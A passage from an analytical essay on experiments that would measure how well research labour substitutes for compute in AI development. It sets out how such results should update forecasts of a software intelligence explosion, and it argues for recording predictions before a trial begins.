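| Standard error | Teams needed, roughly | Odds in favour of σ = 0.5 | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
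| 0.3 | 11 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 117 to 1 | 99% | 93% |

A small trial should barely change the mind of someone convinced that σ = 1. The large trial should change that person's mind, provided that everyone accepts the assumptions behind the two predictions.

With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on compute, σ = 0.5 predicts a 1.42-fold rise and σ = 1 predicts a 2.14-fold rise. The same result of 2.2, with the same standard error of 0.1, then favours σ = 1 by about 13,000 to 1. Two people who put different weights on compute could therefore each conclude from one very precise trial that they were right.

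A supporter of σ = 1 could also keep the equal weights and attribute the result to crowding. If λ is 0.68, σ = 1 also predicts a 2.2-fold rise.

The other arms of the trial can test both explanations. If compute and labour have equal weights, ten times the compute should help as much as ten times the labour. If compute has a weight of 0.67 and σ is 1, ten times the compute should raise output 4.7-fold, much more than ten times the labour would. If crowding is the explanation, ten times the compute and labour together should raise output only about 4.8-fold instead of tenfold.

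The calculation also compares only two values of σ, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights and no crowding, a 2.2-fold rise fits σ = 0.63 better than either, so a result can be strong evidence against σ = 1 without being good evidence that σ is exactly 0.5.

### Who should care about which result

A trial of σ gives someone who thinks r is 0.6 no reason to change their forecast, because they do not expect an explosion even if labour replaces compute easily. The trial matters a great deal to someone who thinks r is 2. In that case, an explosion would follow if σ is above 1, but not if σ equals 1 and compute has a weight of 0.67, because 2 × 0.33 is 0.66, which is below 1.

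Here are some results that the experiments described so far could produce:

| Result | Whose view it should move | What they could still reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour on fixed compute does not even double output, while ten times as much of both raises it almost tenfold | Davidson and Houlden, who assume that σ is 1 | Teams had too little time to reorganise, and AI researchers would adapt faster |
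| Ten times the labour on fixed compute raises output fourfold | People who expect a compute bottleneck | The projects were small, and frontier companies need experiments near full scale |
| Of 50 improvements found at small scale, 40 still work at 10^22 FLOP | People who think that only near-frontier experiments are informative | The largest training runs use thousands of times more compute than that |
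| Only five of the 50 still work | Eth and Davidson, who expect small experiments to teach researchers a lot | Better AI systems may learn to predict which ideas will survive |
| When a company releases new models to its teams in random order, each ECI point adds 20% to research output | Lambert, who expects roughly linear progress | The gains come from easy improvements that will soon run out |
| In the same kind of trial, each ECI point adds 3% | People who expect an explosion within a year or two | The gain per point is rising, so the next models may be different |
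| Agents match people on broad research questions, even when they cannot see a score | People who expect human judgement to remain essential | The projects were too short to require real invention |

A longer trial could test the argument that people need time to reorganise their work around AI, but testing a claim about future AI systems requires repeating the trial with newer models.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

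Even a perfect trial with ten times the labour would leave a wide range of forecasts for an explosion. Take two of the explanations for the 2.2-fold rise, σ = 0.63 without crowding and σ = 1 with crowding (λ = 0.68). They agree at a tenfold increase and then separate:

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.63, λ = 1 | σ = 1, λ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10.6 |

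The four-arm trial could distinguish these explanations only if σ and λ stay the same as labour grows. Nobody can check that with human teams, because no company can give a project a thousand times its usual staff. Experimenters could instead run 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI agent on the same experiment budget and see whether the gains follow either column. The result would apply to those agents, but not necessarily to more varied ones.

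### Numbers that change as AI improves

A trial measures σ or x for one generation of AI systems. An average gain of 9% per ECI point over 16 points could mean 9% throughout, or 3% for the first eight points and 14% for the last eight. In the second case, the current gain per point would already be close to the 15% threshold.

The numbers could also fall after an acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". One of the two reasons they give is that some algorithms have limited room for improvement. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the possible speed, AI can at most double its speed.

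The other reason is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose two steps of a training process each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if the step needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold. During the spurt, x might look high enough for an explosion. Companies could help detect this by recording which kinds of algorithm AI is improving, since those that take little compute to test are likely to improve first.

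### Faster algorithms without broader skills

An acceleration could also be real but narrow, with the skills that matter to the wider economy improving more slowly. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this happens if better algorithms improve those skills less and less, perhaps because the skills require data that is slow to collect.

The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate therefore has an extra term for how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on them changes as efficiency grows. Suppose the feedback on efficiency adds up to 1.2, enough for efficiency to accelerate. If each doubling of efficiency also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by about 19%, the extra term is −0.3. The total is then 0.9, so broad capabilities do not accelerate.

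METR's pilot shows how this can confuse a debate. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were divided. So two people could agree on the forecast but expect very different worlds. Chan and colleagues think that AI might become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover a way to learn from much less data, which could quickly improve broader skills.

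Speedruns and coding benchmarks mostly measure narrow skills. To find out whether broad skills improve as fast as algorithms do, experimenters would have to test each new model on work with slow or expensive feedback, such as laboratory biology.

Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) raises a similar problem within AI research. His central estimate of the returns is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion requires both to be above 1. Returns to efficiency exceed 1 in 56% of his simulations and returns to capability in 85%, but both do in only 49%.

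The capability estimate comes from METR's data on how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. Tadepalli calculates that each time the length of these tasks doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI. The estimate is too high if some short tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run, remain difficult for AI.

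In these simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the elasticity of substitution would resolve only 2% of the uncertainty. This is a weak reason to skip trials of σ, because Tadepalli's elasticity mainly measures how well one research task can replace another, and he assumes that it is below 1. His model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a trial that measures how well labour can replace experiments.

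### Recording predictions before the trial

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes how some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree about timelines.

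Before a trial begins, the organisers could ask people on each side to write down:

- the output they expect from each arm, with a range
- the weights and the value of λ behind those predictions, and how the organisers should estimate them from the data
- their probability of a software intelligence explosion now, and what it would be after each possible result
- any reason why the trial might miss the effect they believe in, and how likely they think that is

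The last item allows excuses but fixes in advance how much they can weaken the evidence. Suppose a supporter of σ = 1 says beforehand that there is a 20% chance of a low result even if they are right, because the teams may not have time to reorganise. If σ = 0.5 would produce a low result 90% of the time, a low result still favours σ = 0.5 by 4.5 to 1.

Organisers can also check whether each person's answers are consistent, preferably before the data arrive. Someone might give an explosion a 20% chance now, 35% after a high result and 10% after a low one. Those answers are consistent only if that person thinks a high result is 40% likely (0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20). If they put the chance of a high result at 70%, at least one of their answers is wrong.

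Forecasters already explain their changes of mind in public. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shortened its timelines and listed the evidence, including a faster trend in METR's data. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate coding. He cut it from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This openness is commendable, but without a prediction made before the release, nobody can tell whether a less impressive model would have led him to raise the estimate.

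Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would force planners to reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasts to depend on specific conditions, as some of METR's did, and surveys to show whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A trial of σ can help resolve only disagreements about facts or theories.

Recording the predictions would add little to the cost. If 50 people each spent two hours on it at $150 an hour, the total would be $15,000, compared with about $1.8 million in pay for the cheapest version of the 28-team trial.
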